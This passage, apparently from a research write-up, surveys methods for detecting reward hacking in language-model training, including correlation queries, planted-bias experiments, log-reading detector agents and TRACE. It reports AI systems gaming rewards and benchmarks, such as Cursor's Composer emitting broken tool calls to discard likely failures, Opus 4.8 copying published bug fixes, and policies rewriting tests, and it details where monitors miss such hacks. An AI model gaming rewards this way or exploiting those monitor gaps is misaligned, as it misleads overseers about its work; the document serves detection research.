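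Noisy labels could produce such gaps, but if noise were the only cause, r(m,Y) would be at least r(m,R) × r(R,Y), as the section on outcome data explains. The reward models agreed with the labels on 61.5%, 70% and 80% of pairs, which the same formula converts to correlations of 0.35, 0.59 and 0.81. The products are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.54. r(m,Y) is clearly below the product for WebGPT and RLCD, but too close to it for Stack to tell. These comparisons are approximate because the two correlations come from different sets of answers.

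Singhal and colleagues also ran an experiment that few teams would think of. They threw away the reward model and rewarded length alone, with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1| for a target length L. A panel of language models then compared the results with the starting model's answers:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
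| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The learned reward models did no better than a reward based only on length. The panel may have favored long answers to some extent, but on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers did worse than training on length, even though the picked answers were longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model rules out repetitive padding, so the policy has to write something more descriptive to make its answers longer. If so, length was partly a by-product of better answers, and it would have been partly wrong to treat the flag as proof of gaming.

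The clearest sign that the reward gave too much weight to length comes from rebalancing the preference data for Stack. Singhal and colleagues removed preference pairs until longer answers were no more likely to win than shorter ones, and the correlation between the reward model's scores and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The policy trained with this reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and the panel preferred them to answers from standard training in 57% of comparisons. The same change had little effect on RLCD, where the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

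### Searching preference data for shortcuts

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for suspect features, including ones less obvious than length. It shows a language model batches of unlabeled examples and asks for recurring surface patterns that should not matter. The model writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. After repairing faulty code and merging duplicates, the program tests every pattern against the labels, applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and repeats the test on held-out data.

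They applied this search to RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers in six subsets. These are some of the patterns it found:

| Subset | Pattern | More common in answers that were | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | more than 300 words | rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | more than three bullet points | rejected | 6.11 |
| Focus | the phrase "In summary," | rejected | 4.94 |
| Safety | refusal phrase, with a prompt about personal information | chosen | 161 |
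| Safety | apologetic language | chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | chosen | 2.83 |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the Focus subset, 82% of answers with more than 300 words were rejected ones, so the odds are 0.82/0.18 ≈ 4.6. The odds ratio of 6.39 means that these odds are 6.39 times those for shorter answers. The odds for shorter answers are therefore about 0.71, which means that about 42% of them were rejected ones.

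The program found the refusals and headers without being told to look for them. Length is a slightly weaker discovery because the language model's instructions mention it as an example of a structural pattern.

Long answers lose in the Focus subset, but they won more often than not in all three of Singhal and colleagues' datasets. A reward model that learned from one of those datasets to favor length would have a positive r(m,R) and a negative r(m,Y) on Focus, which is the strongest evidence of gaming that the query can find. However, Ravuru and Srivastava did not score the answers with a reward model, so their results give only r(m,Y).

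Some of the patterns are probably not shortcuts. Declining to reveal personal information is often the right answer, and the odds ratio of 161 may mostly reflect that. In the Ties subset, responses that named the Harry Potter houses were more likely to be chosen, presumably because a few questions asked for a house. The search pooled all the prompts in a subset, and centring by prompt would remove false leads of this kind.

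Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments on other data suggest that a model may not rely on a pattern just because the search finds a correlation. In a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, the search produced ten patterns. They edited each pattern out of the text without changing the right answer, then checked whether the model's prediction changed. The language model BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa relied on six. Neither measurably relied on the pattern with the largest odds ratio, 10.01, although with only 27 edited examples the test could easily have missed an effect. In reviews sorted by sentiment, 13 patterns had enough examples to test, and BERT relied on none of them.

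The search could help the standing query mainly by adding columns to the log table. Finding and checking the patterns for the sentence task cost about $2.40 in model fees, and each line of code that survived the checks can become a column of unrewarded metrics. The search cannot supply columns for shortcuts that depend on a text's meaning, such as a confident false claim, because the code inspects only the text's surface.

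### Planting a bias and watching the policy find it

Real training runs rarely come with a record of when gaming began. Wang and colleagues created such a record with the planted bonus of 0.5 described earlier. Their environment, CHERRL, also logs the judge's score without the bonus, called the clean score. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and on HealthBench. On each dataset, they planted four biases, one at a time, in favour of particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a rigid format.

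They dated the onset of hacking to the step when the average reward had diverged from the average clean score and the feature had become common among the answers with the highest rewards. Because any threshold is arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the step at which most pairs agreed. The last column below gives the trained model's score on a benchmark for the same kind of task, which is IFBench for VerInstruct and HealthBench's own for the medical runs.

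| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | none | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | none | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
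| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The policy did not learn to use blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the rigid format on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues think both were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover during training.

Every hacked model scored lower on HealthBench than the model trained without a planted bias. But the model that learned blessing phrases and the one that learned particular words still scored slightly above the starting model's 42.8. A team that compared them only with the starting model would have reported progress. Those two runs would also not count as hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* if the starting model were the reference policy.

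A poorly chosen outside metric could have hidden the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5 and the one trained without a bias scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the comparing model favors some of the same features that the policy had learned to produce.

### Why entangled biases surfaced sooner

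The odds ratios in the CHERRL table link the planted feature with success during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. Write B for an answer that contains the feature and T for an answer that succeeds, meaning that its clean score is above 0.5. Then

OR = [P(B | T) / (1 − P(B | T))] / [P(B | not T) / (1 − P(B | not T))].

If 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the odds would be 0.111 and 0.205, giving an odds ratio of 0.54. The odds ratio for self-praise is close to this in both datasets.

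Within each dataset, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that a feature that often appears in successful answers becomes more common as those answers do, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus, while a feature that appears mostly in failures becomes rarer.

The drift formula gives a rough idea of how much this should matter. If answers with the feature have clean scores that differ by d from those of other answers, the covariance between the feature and the reward is

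P(B) × (1 − P(B)) × (d + 0.5).

If self-praising answers score 0.15 lower on the clean judge, the bracket falls from 0.50 to 0.35, so self-praise should spread about 70% as fast as an equally common neutral feature. That slowdown is too small to explain the fourfold difference between steps 116 and 478. How often the starting model produced each feature probably matters too, since a rare feature takes longer to become visible. With only one run for each of the six onsets, the two explanations are hard to separate.

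After the policy found a bias, the bias spread faster when the model could produce the feature more easily. When Wang and colleagues directly asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the particular words every time and self-praise in 95% of attempts, but the rigid format in only 66%. Format was also the only bias that spread slowly after onset, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. In most of the other runs, a team would have had little time between the first signs and full exploitation.

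### An agent that reads the log

Wang and colleagues also built a detector, a language model agent that searches the training log for the step at which hacking began. It has access to the step, prompt, answer, rubric and reward of each rollout, but not the clean score or any other outcome. It can read samples, count words, run its own Python code and keep notes on its hypotheses. Typically, the agent compares early answers with late ones, guesses at a shortcut, measures how common the shortcut is at several steps, and then narrows the search to the steps where it becomes more common.

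They compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a fixed monitor. The monitor reads three answers and their reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately. The table shows each detector's total distance from the onset, in steps, across the six hacked runs.

| Detector | Hacked runs missed | Total distance from onset, in steps | Approximate cost per run |
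|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 120 | $0.05 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 167 | not reported |
| Claude Code with four different models | 0 | 198 to 420 | $0.06 to $1.56 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 | 217 (three runs only) | $0.003 |
| Fixed monitor that also sees the reward | 3 | 300 (three runs only) | $0.003 |

Of the best agent's 120 steps, 82 came from the format run, where the change was so gradual that the 12 pairs of thresholds put the onset anywhere from step 301 to step 443. The agent chose 383. Both versions of the fixed monitor missed all three HealthBench runs. A friendly closing line looks harmless in any one medical answer and becomes suspicious only when compared across steps, because it was rare at step 50 and everywhere by step 150. Showing the monitor the reward did not help, because the monitor still never compared one step with another. The standing query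 has the same advantage as the agent here because it works on whole windows of rollouts.

The results are weaker evidence that the agent would work as an alarm. It searched finished logs, in which the late answers were full of the shortcut, so the results measure how well it can date hacking afterwards, not how early it would have detected it. All six test runs contained hacking. There are no results for clean runs, or for the two where the policy never found the bias, so the agent's false positive rate is unknown.

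The agent also named the wrong cause in some runs. In the HealthBench run with a planted phrase, the better version of the agent attributed the problem to increasingly long responses, even though it cited the phrase "feel free" as evidence. A team that acted on this diagnosis would have added a length penalty and left the real fault in place.

A more basic limitation is that the agent has no outcome data. It looks for patterns that become more common and go with high rewards, which amounts to using r(m,R) without r(m,Y), and good habits can fit that description too. The agent can read the answers and judge whether a pattern looks like padding, which seems to have been enough for self-praise and stock phrases. This judgement would be less reliable for a behaviour such as reading more files, which looks sensible whether or not it helps.

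CHERRL's logs contain both the reward and the clean score, so they would be a good place to test the query. A rough calculation suggests that it might do well. If clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a planted phrase unrelated to quality appears in 1% of answers, the phrase correlates about 0.16 with the reward and zero with the outcome, which is enough for a flag. Wang and colleagues' definition of onset requires the feature in at least 15% of the highest-scoring answers, so the query could flag the phrase well before onset. But somebody must have logged that phrase, or a program like the one in *UNMASK* must have proposed it.

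### Two cases from a coding agent in use

The examples so far come from experiments. Jackson and colleagues report two hacks by Composer, Cursor's coding model, when the company trained it on the reactions of real users. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns the reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of tests before release. The cycle takes about five hours.

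The reward hack that monitoring caught involved Composer's edits to users' code. Part of the reward depended on these edits, and a bad one could lower it. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants its model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function did nothing to discourage asking too often. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits had begun to fall, and it changed the reward function.

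An exemption list could have hidden this metric, because edits feed into the reward. The case still differs considerably from the standing query, because Jackson and colleagues describe a trend in one metric, not a comparison of two correlations. The query might have struggled to catch the problem. A natural outcome for a coding agent is whether an edit survives in the user's code, which Cursor uses to compare versions of the model. But a rollout that ends in a question has no edit, so its outcome would be blank and the query would drop it, even though these are the rows needed to detect the problem.

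The second hack also came from dropped rows. The training pipeline discarded any rollout with an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the low reward. If 60 of 100 rollouts succeed and earn 1, and the other 40 fail and earn 0, the average reward is 0.60. If 20 of the failures contain a broken call and are discarded, the average over the remaining 80 is 0.75, although no more tasks have succeeded. A count of discarded rollouts at each step would reveal this, but a correlation computed on the remaining 80 rows would not. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and treating them as failures.

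Jackson and colleagues also mention that models may learn to split code into artificially small functions to game a complexity measure, though they give this as a general example, not as something Composer did. The query could plausibly catch this if the log included the number of functions. That number should rise with the reward, but there is little reason to expect it to be higher when the code works.

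Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because users who want their work done won't tolerate it. This argument has some merit, but with the clarifying questions, the reward already included users' reactions, and the hack still grew until the company looked at a different metric.

The account comes from the company that sells the product. It omits which metrics Cursor monitors, why someone checked the edit rate, and how many alarms were false. It also can't include hacks that nobody found. It is good evidence that such hacks occur in a commercial product and that monitoring a simple metric can expose one, but it doesn't show how often monitoring fails.

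### Teachers who changed the answers

The best-tested case comes from schools. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers in Chicago's public schools who had cheated on their classes' standardised tests. Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat* lists methods such as giving pupils the answers, altering their answer sheets, or obtaining the exam beforehand and teaching its questions.

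The test score corresponds to the reward, and what the pupils have learned is what the schools want. Jacob and Levitt had every answer that pupils in third to eighth grade gave to the mathematics and reading questions. They looked for classrooms where scores rose unexpectedly in one year and gained little in the next, and where pupils also gave suspiciously similar answers.

Neither sign is enough on its own. The Chicago Reporter pointed out that large gains may simply mean good teaching, and a rising reward curve may likewise reflect real improvement. The odd answers link the gain to a possible cause, and the missing follow-through suggests that the pupils had not learned what the score implied. Together they serve roughly the same purpose as a high r(m,R) and a low r(m,Y) in the query.

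The method then faced a test that none of the machine learning cases has had. In spring 2002, the school system gave a second, closely monitored exam to more than 100 classrooms that Jacob and Levitt had helped to choose. As Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Catching Cheating Teachers*, report, the results differed sharply between groups:

| Classrooms | Result on the second exam |
|---|---|
| Flagged as likely cheaters | large fall in scores |
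| Large gains, but judged unlikely to have cheated | kept their gains |
| Chosen at random | kept their gains |

The middle row makes the result convincing. High scores are partly luck and tend to fall the next time, but if that explained the fall among the flagged classrooms, the other classrooms with large gains should have fallen too. A team could check its own flags the same way, by collecting fresh outcomes for the flagged rollouts, for unflagged rollouts with equally high rewards, and for a random sample.

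Jacob and Levitt had two advantages that limit the comparison with the query. They chose their answer patterns because they knew how teachers cheat, whereas the query only covers a list of metrics that may not include the right one. They also judged whole classrooms over two years, so they had far more evidence about each suspect than a single rollout provides.

They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that its frequency responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. The true rate could be higher, because a teacher who fills in the same string of correct answers on twenty sheets leaves a pattern, but one who has seen the exam and spends a month teaching its questions may not.

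## What does the query miss?

The query compares rollouts using logged metrics and a measured outcome. It misses reward hacking when the rollouts don't differ from one another, when nobody logged the relevant metric, or when nobody measured the outcome.

### Rare gaming

Suppose that a hack always earns a reward of 1, and that honest attempts earn 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Let m be 1 for a hack and 0 for an honest attempt. If a share p of rollouts are hacks, the average reward is p + (1 − p)q, and the covariance of m and R is p(1 − p)(1 − q). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

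r(m,R) = √[p(1 − q) / (p + (1 − p)q)].

The table shows this correlation when one rollout in a thousand is a hack, and how many rollouts a team needs to distinguish it from zero with 80% power at the 5% significance level. The last column gives the share of rollouts that must be hacks for the correlation to reach 0.10, the query's minimum.

| Honest success rate, q | r(m,R) at p = 0.001 | Rollouts needed | Share of hacks needed for r(m,R) = 0.10 |
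|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 2,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 12,000 | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 71,000 | 9% |

The estimate of 2,000 rollouts is somewhat optimistic. A sample of that size contains two hacks on average, but it has a 14% chance of containing none. An 80% chance of seeing at least two hacks requires about 3,000 rollouts.

The minimum is a bigger problem than the sample size, because more data won't raise a true correlation of 0.06 above 0.10. It can even exclude a metric with a large gap. With q = 0.9 and hacks in 5% of rollouts, r(m,R) is only 0.07. If every hack fails on the outcome and every honest attempt gets the same result on both measures, r(m,Y) is −0.56, so the gap is 0.63. The query still drops the metric because its correlation with the reward is below 0.10. A separate list of metrics with a large gap and a weak positive correlation with the reward would catch this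 case, but it would also include some harmless metrics.

For very rare hacks, reading the rollouts that scored well on the reward but failed on the outcome works better than correlation. In a log of 12,000 rollouts with q = 0.6 and p = 0.001, if noise in the outcome makes 5% of the honest successes look like failures, about 360 honest rollouts and 12 hacks will have a high reward and a failed outcome. Hacks make up about 3% of this group, compared with 0.1% of the log, so reading 100 of these rollouts will turn up about three hacks.

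A high honest success rate also slows the spread of a hack. The drift formula gives the share of hacks a growth rate of p(1 − p)(1 − q), which is half as large at q = 0.6 as at q = 0.2. The experiments in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* fit this. Training on easier coding problems slowed hacking and lowered its final rate, and doubling training from 400 to 800 steps barely changed that rate.

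### Rare at first, dominant later

A low rate of hacking early in training is poor evidence that a hack will stay rare. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Some policies that hacked more before training reached onset much later than policies that had hacked less, and repeated runs with identical settings also differed.

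In one of their two environments, the prompt shows some example tests, and a program that passes only those tests still earns the full reward. At first, most such programs were ordinary wrong solutions, and few had the expected answers hard-coded. Yet the hard-coded programs eventually dominated training. Generating more rollouts per prompt made this happen earlier, presumably because training had more chances to find these rare programs.

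Deng and colleagues' remedy is a simulator. It gives each prompt a probability of producing a correct, hacking or other rollout, draws simulated rollouts, and updates the probabilities using effects learned from a few real runs. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset of hacking for eight untried training recipes on the larger one. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each recipe.

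They then used the simulator to choose four orders for the training problems. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, tended to make hacking begin earlier. Although easier datasets slow hacking, an easy start leaves the hard problems for later, when honest attempts have a low q and a hack faces little competition.

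The simulator needs a detector that already recognises the hack, so it cannot predict an unknown one. A team could still use it to decide how often to run the query, since a recipe with an early predicted onset needs shorter windows.

### When nearly every rollout is a hack

At the other extreme, where almost every rollout is a hack, the formula gives a high correlation, close to √(1 − q), but few honest rollouts are left to estimate it from. If 99% of rollouts are hacks, and they occur independently, 92% of groups of eight contain only hacks. Centring turns every value of m in such a group into zero, so only about 19 of 250 groups would contribute to the correlation. Once every rollout is a hack, the correlation is undefined, PostgreSQL returns an empty value, and the script drops the metric without warning. The query should therefore list the metrics that no longer vary.

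To restore the comparison, the team can have the reference policy attempt the same prompts, add those rollouts to the window, and centre by prompt alone. Edits to test files would again be associated with a higher reward but no better outcome. The same would be true of everything else that changed during training without improving the work, so this check can narrow the list of possible causes but cannot identify which one raised the reward.

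### Behaviour that no column records

The query cannot flag a metric that nobody logged. Few teams would have thought to count mentions of goblins before OpenAI's models began mentioning them unusually often. Some behaviour also causes its own rows to be dropped from the data, as Composer's broken tool calls did, and the query would miss it even if every metric were logged.

A program that proposes surface patterns, like the one in *UNMASK*, can supply more columns, but it misses tricks that depend on meaning. Language models that read whole rollouts catch more of these tricks but still miss many. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested such models on 517 records of coding sessions, covering 54 categories of hack. GPT-5.2 detected 45% of the hacks when it judged each session alone and 63% when it could compare several. The models had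 more difficulty with hacks that can be recognized only from context than with those visible in the syntax.

The policy's internal activity is another source of columns. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to break this activity down into many separate features, then trains simple classifiers on them. Signs of hacking often appeared in these features before they appeared in the final output. The experiments used a single benchmark and a few model families, and the paper warns that the features may be less stable under other conditions. This is a serious concern for a monitor that runs throughout training, because reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy.

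Adding thousands of columns need not make the test too strict to be useful. With 10,000 metrics, the Bonferroni correction requires a test statistic of about 4.6. In a window of 2,000 independent rollouts with r(R,Y) = 0.60, a gap of 0.10 gives a statistic of about 5, which still passes. Working out what individual features represent is a greater burden than the statistical correction.

### Patterns that a single correlation cannot show

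A metric may be in the log and still escape, because correlation measures only straight-line relations. Suppose that a judge favours answers of about 500 words, whatever they say:

| Length in words | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The reward rises with length up to the average and then falls, so both its linear and rank correlations with length are zero, even though length determines it completely. The distance from the average length would have a correlation of −1 with the reward, so it makes sense to log this kind of distance for every metric that has a natural midpoint.

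Some tricks involve two metrics at once. Imagine a coding agent that can fool the visible tests either by deleting a failing test or by adding an empty function with the name the test expects. Doing both causes an error. If each of the four combinations is equally common, the average rewards might be:

| | No empty function | Empty function |
|---|---|---|
| No test deleted | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Test deleted | 0.8 | 0.2 |

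Rollouts with a deleted test have an average reward of 0.5, and so do rollouts without one. Rollouts with and without the empty function also average 0.5. Neither metric correlates with the reward, although the two together predict it perfectly.

With 20 metrics there are only 190 pairs, so the team can test them all. For larger combinations, the team can train a flexible model, such as a set of decision trees, to predict the reward from the outcome and every metric. If this model predicts the reward on new prompts much better than a model given only the outcome, some combination of metrics is raising the reward independently of success. Like a partial correlation, this test is sensitive to noise in the outcome.

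*hacktrace* (2026) compares detectors of hacking in generated code, and its results suggest that simple features can work well in combination. One detector, a logistic regression, estimated the probability of hacking from a weighted sum of 22 such features. Given a hacked and an honest attempt at the same problem, it ranked the hacked one as more suspicious 98.5% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the best detector. But both learned from examples labelled as hacking or honest, which a team facing an unknown trick doesn't have.

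### An outcome that the same trick can raise

When a bias is correlated with success, the gap between the reward and the outcome measure stays small for a while. If a trick raises the outcome measure as well as the reward, the gap can disappear permanently.

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes Cursor's 2026 audit of attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which models fix real bugs in public software. People have already fixed these bugs, so a model with internet access can look up the answers. Cursor had an auditing agent read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without telling the agent which ones had passed. In 57% of the attempts, the model had found the published fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it had extracted the fix from the project's version history. The model had retrieved the fix in 63%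 of the successful attempts.

Cursor then deleted the version history before each attempt, restored it for scoring, and blocked all network access except to approved package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Retrieved fixes made up 63% of the successful ones, or about 55 of the original 87 points, but sealing lowered the score by 14 points. If sealing only prevented retrieval, the model could work out roughly three quarters of those fixes without looking them up. It therefore looked up answers far more often than it needed to, and the drop in score greatly understates how common retrieval was.

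A standing query with hidden tests as its outcome would have missed all of this. A copied fix works, so it passes the hidden tests as well as the visible ones, and the number of web searches would correlate about equally with the reward and the outcome. The score no longer measures the ability to fix a bug nobody has fixed before, and no test of the finished program can reveal that.

The outcome has to come from sealed reruns of a random sample of prompts. A rerun is a new rollout, so it can't fill in the missing outcome for an old row. The team can instead check whether the prompts with the most web searches also show the largest drop when sealed. This needs a separate calculation because the query's centring removes all differences between prompts.

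An outcome measure can also become unreliable over time. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point when Cursor sealed the same benchmark, so a team that had validated its outcome measure on that model would have found nothing wrong.

The audit examined only an evaluation, not a training log. Its 63% figure depends on the judgement of an auditing agent whose error rate Jain does not report. The size of the drop also varied with the prompt. For example, telling the model to keep working without stopping led to more hacking attempts. The benchmark's maintainers have since removed the later version history from their own copies.

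### When the reward and the outcome are one function

In some training pipelines, the same function computes the reward and the accuracy on the dashboard. Suppose it counts a mathematics answer as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the text. A policy that lists many numbers will then raise both its reward and its reported accuracy. R and Y are the same column, so r(m,R) equals r(m,Y) for every metric m, and the query always returns an empty list.

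This fault is easy to spot, because r(R,Y) is exactly 1 and the formula for Z then divides by zero. Near-copies are harder to recognise, because two functions that share the code for extracting the answer might correlate at 0.97, which looks like an excellent reward. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a LessWrong post, refers to an earlier experiment by the same author in which a single training run could look like an improvement, a failure or a reversal, depending on how it was measured. A team should therefore check how its outcome measure extracts answers as carefully as it checks the reward.

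### An outcome that is too coarse

The same post reports an experiment in which a valid but crude outcome metric hid the damage. A small language model with half a billion parameters played Wordle, where the player has six guesses to find a secret word. After each guess, green marks a correct letter in the right place and yellow marks a correct letter in the wrong place. The flawed reward gave more credit for yellow than for green. It still seemed a reasonable proxy, because a trained policy received 1.72 times as much reward as random play, and the reward had a correlation of 0.67 with a graded outcome that gives more credit for solving the game in fewer guesses.

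The table compares the starting policy with one that had learned to collect yellow letters for several turns before solving the game. Both played the same 200 secret words.

| | Starting policy | Hacking policy |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reward | 0.390 | 0.527 |
| Games solved | 0.530 | 0.645 |
| Graded outcome | 0.245 | 0.207 |
| Average number of turns | 5.01 | 5.35 |

The hacking policy solves a clearly larger share of games, but it solves them more slowly, which shows up only in the graded outcome. In a log with equal numbers of games from the two policies, collecting yellow letters would correlate about 0.12 with solving the game but negatively with the graded outcome. The coarse outcome narrows the gap and makes the trick look like a useful habit. Teams can avoid this by recording how well a rollout succeeded, such as the time or number of steps it took, as well as whether it succeeded.

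The evidence for this decline is weak. The experiment used a single seed, and the hacking policy did worse than the starting one on 35% of the words and better on about 36%, so the lower average comes from larger losses in some games. An earlier candidate had shown a larger decline, of 0.051, which disappeared in two repeat runs. The author also produced the hacking policy by training the model to imitate a scripted player, after seven attempts to produce one with reinforcement learning failed.

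The post's main question was whether logs from a trusted policy can reveal that a new policy is hacking. The author computed importance weights, which compare how likely each policy was to play the logged games. When the two policies differ greatly, a few games carry nearly all the weight and the effective sample size drops sharply. It fell to zero for all three hacking policies tested, but it also fell to 3% of the logged games, below the author's threshold of 5%, for a policy that had simply become much better at Wordle.

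The author then used six diagnostics to compare a hacking policy with a benign one about equally far from the trusted policy. A diagnostic counted as specific to hacking if it tracked the difference between estimated reward and estimated outcome clearly more closely than it tracked distance. None of the six met this standard. Nearly all of them measured the importance weights, and the correlation gap was not among them, so the result provides little evidence about the query itself. It does weaken the case for using distance from an old policy as a substitute for outcome data.

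### Correlations that survive hacking

A high correlation between reward and outcome does not rule out hacking. Pan and colleagues showed this in 2022, using small policies in simulators rather than language models. For each policy examined, they correlated the faulty reward with the true reward over 30 rollouts, once early in training and once at the checkpoint with the highest faulty reward. The correlation was usually lower at the later checkpoint but still high. Of the four environments tested, it was negative only in the motorway simulation that rewarded average speed.

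Thirty rollouts give only a rough estimate of the correlation. A measured value of 0.80, for example, would have a 95% interval from about 0.62 to 0.90. The correlation was still of some use as a warning, since the pairs of rewards with the highest correlations showed no hacking and the negatively correlated pair showed the most. Between these extremes, hacking occurred even when the correlation was clearly positive.

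The query can miss hacking that shifts all of a policy's rollouts together, because correlation depends only on differences among them. If a policy adopts a trick that adds 0.2 to every reward and subtracts 0.3 from every outcome, r(R,Y) and every gap stay the same. The pandemic simulation is a plausible example. The faulty reward left out the political downside of restrictions, and the larger policy imposed them early, before hospitals showed much sign of infection. If it did this in every simulated epidemic, a column for early restrictions would hardly vary.

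The easiest remedy is to plot the average reward and the average outcome together, because a shift that doesn't change the correlations still widens the gap between the averages. The plot cannot identify the trick, but it can prompt the team to compare new rollouts with old ones.

### Sudden onset

In four of the five cases where Pan and colleagues saw the true reward fall, it fell abruptly as they increased the size of the policy. In the motorway simulation, small policies let the controlled car merge, and only those above a certain size blocked the on-ramp. Nothing in the small policies' rollouts would have predicted this. If the query finds no reward hacking, that result therefore applies to the model that produced the log, not to a larger model trained on the same reward.

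Behaviour can also change abruptly within a run, sometimes after attempts to hack seem to have stopped. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that trained on LeetCode problems in an environment with a loophole. For about the first ten steps, they tried to rewrite the tests and failed. From step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time with a method that worked. The pattern held for both models studied and for all five random seeds.

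The query would have shown little wrong in the first two phases. While rewriting fails, it goes with a low reward and presumably a poor outcome, so the two need not diverge. Once rewriting becomes rare, there are few cases to correlate. A team that stopped monitoring at step 25 would have missed the hack. Attempts at a trick may decline only because the policy has not yet learned to do it well, so the columns that track it are worth monitoring for the rest of the run.

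Some delay after a sudden change is unavoidable, but frequent checkpoints limit how much training the team has to discard.

### Detectors that need no outcome

Many of these blind spots involve the outcome, so detectors that don't need one are attractive. The distance-based detectors that Pan and colleagues tested are an early example, but none was reliable on every task. The best result was a ranking score of 88.9% on one traffic task, where nine of the 12 policies were bad. Flagging every policy in that task would have given an F1 of 0.86, only slightly below the 0.90 that the detector reached with the most favourable threshold.

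A more recent method, TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), measures how much reasoning a model needs to earn its reward (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, presented at ICLR 2026). It is based on the assumption that exploiting a loophole is easier than solving the task. A model that has found the answer in its prompt may write a page of plausible algebra, but it could have answered after the first line.

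TRACE cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points, from near the beginning to the end, and forces the model to answer at each one. On math problems, it samples five answers per point and averages their rewards. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of this average against the share of reasoning kept. The score is low for an honest model, which earns most of its reward near the end, and high for a model that uses a loophole, which earns the reward almost at once. A response counts as hacking if its score exceeds the model's average score before training.

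The researchers tested the method on planted loopholes. In mathematics, either the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, or the scoring program accepted any negative number. One model trained with the disguised answers got 75.2% of problems right when the disguised answer was correct, 19.6% when there was none, and 1.3% when it was wrong. A model trained without the loophole got about 27% in all three cases.

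For comparison, a language model with 72 billion parameters read the full reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. The table gives each method's F1:

| Trained model | Answer in prompt: reader | Answer in prompt: TRACE | Negative numbers: reader | Negative numbers: TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
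| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.88 |

The paper's headline gain for mathematics is over 65%, although the average F1 across these eight cases rises by about half, from 0.60 to 0.91. The headline gain for programming tasks is over 30%, but the scores are lower, at 0.59 to 0.65 for TRACE and 0.05 to 0.46 for a reader with 32 billion parameters.

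A team could add the TRACE score to the log as an extra column to complement the query. In these experiments, reasoning length and distance from the starting policy changed similarly whether or not the model was hacking, while the TRACE score rose only in models that hacked. Each score requires many additional answers, so a team would probably compute it only for a sample of rollouts.

The method has blind spots of its own, most of which Wang, Joshi and colleagues describe themselves:

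- It needs written reasoning. One of their models learned to skip the reasoning altogether, and they had to leave it out of the comparison.
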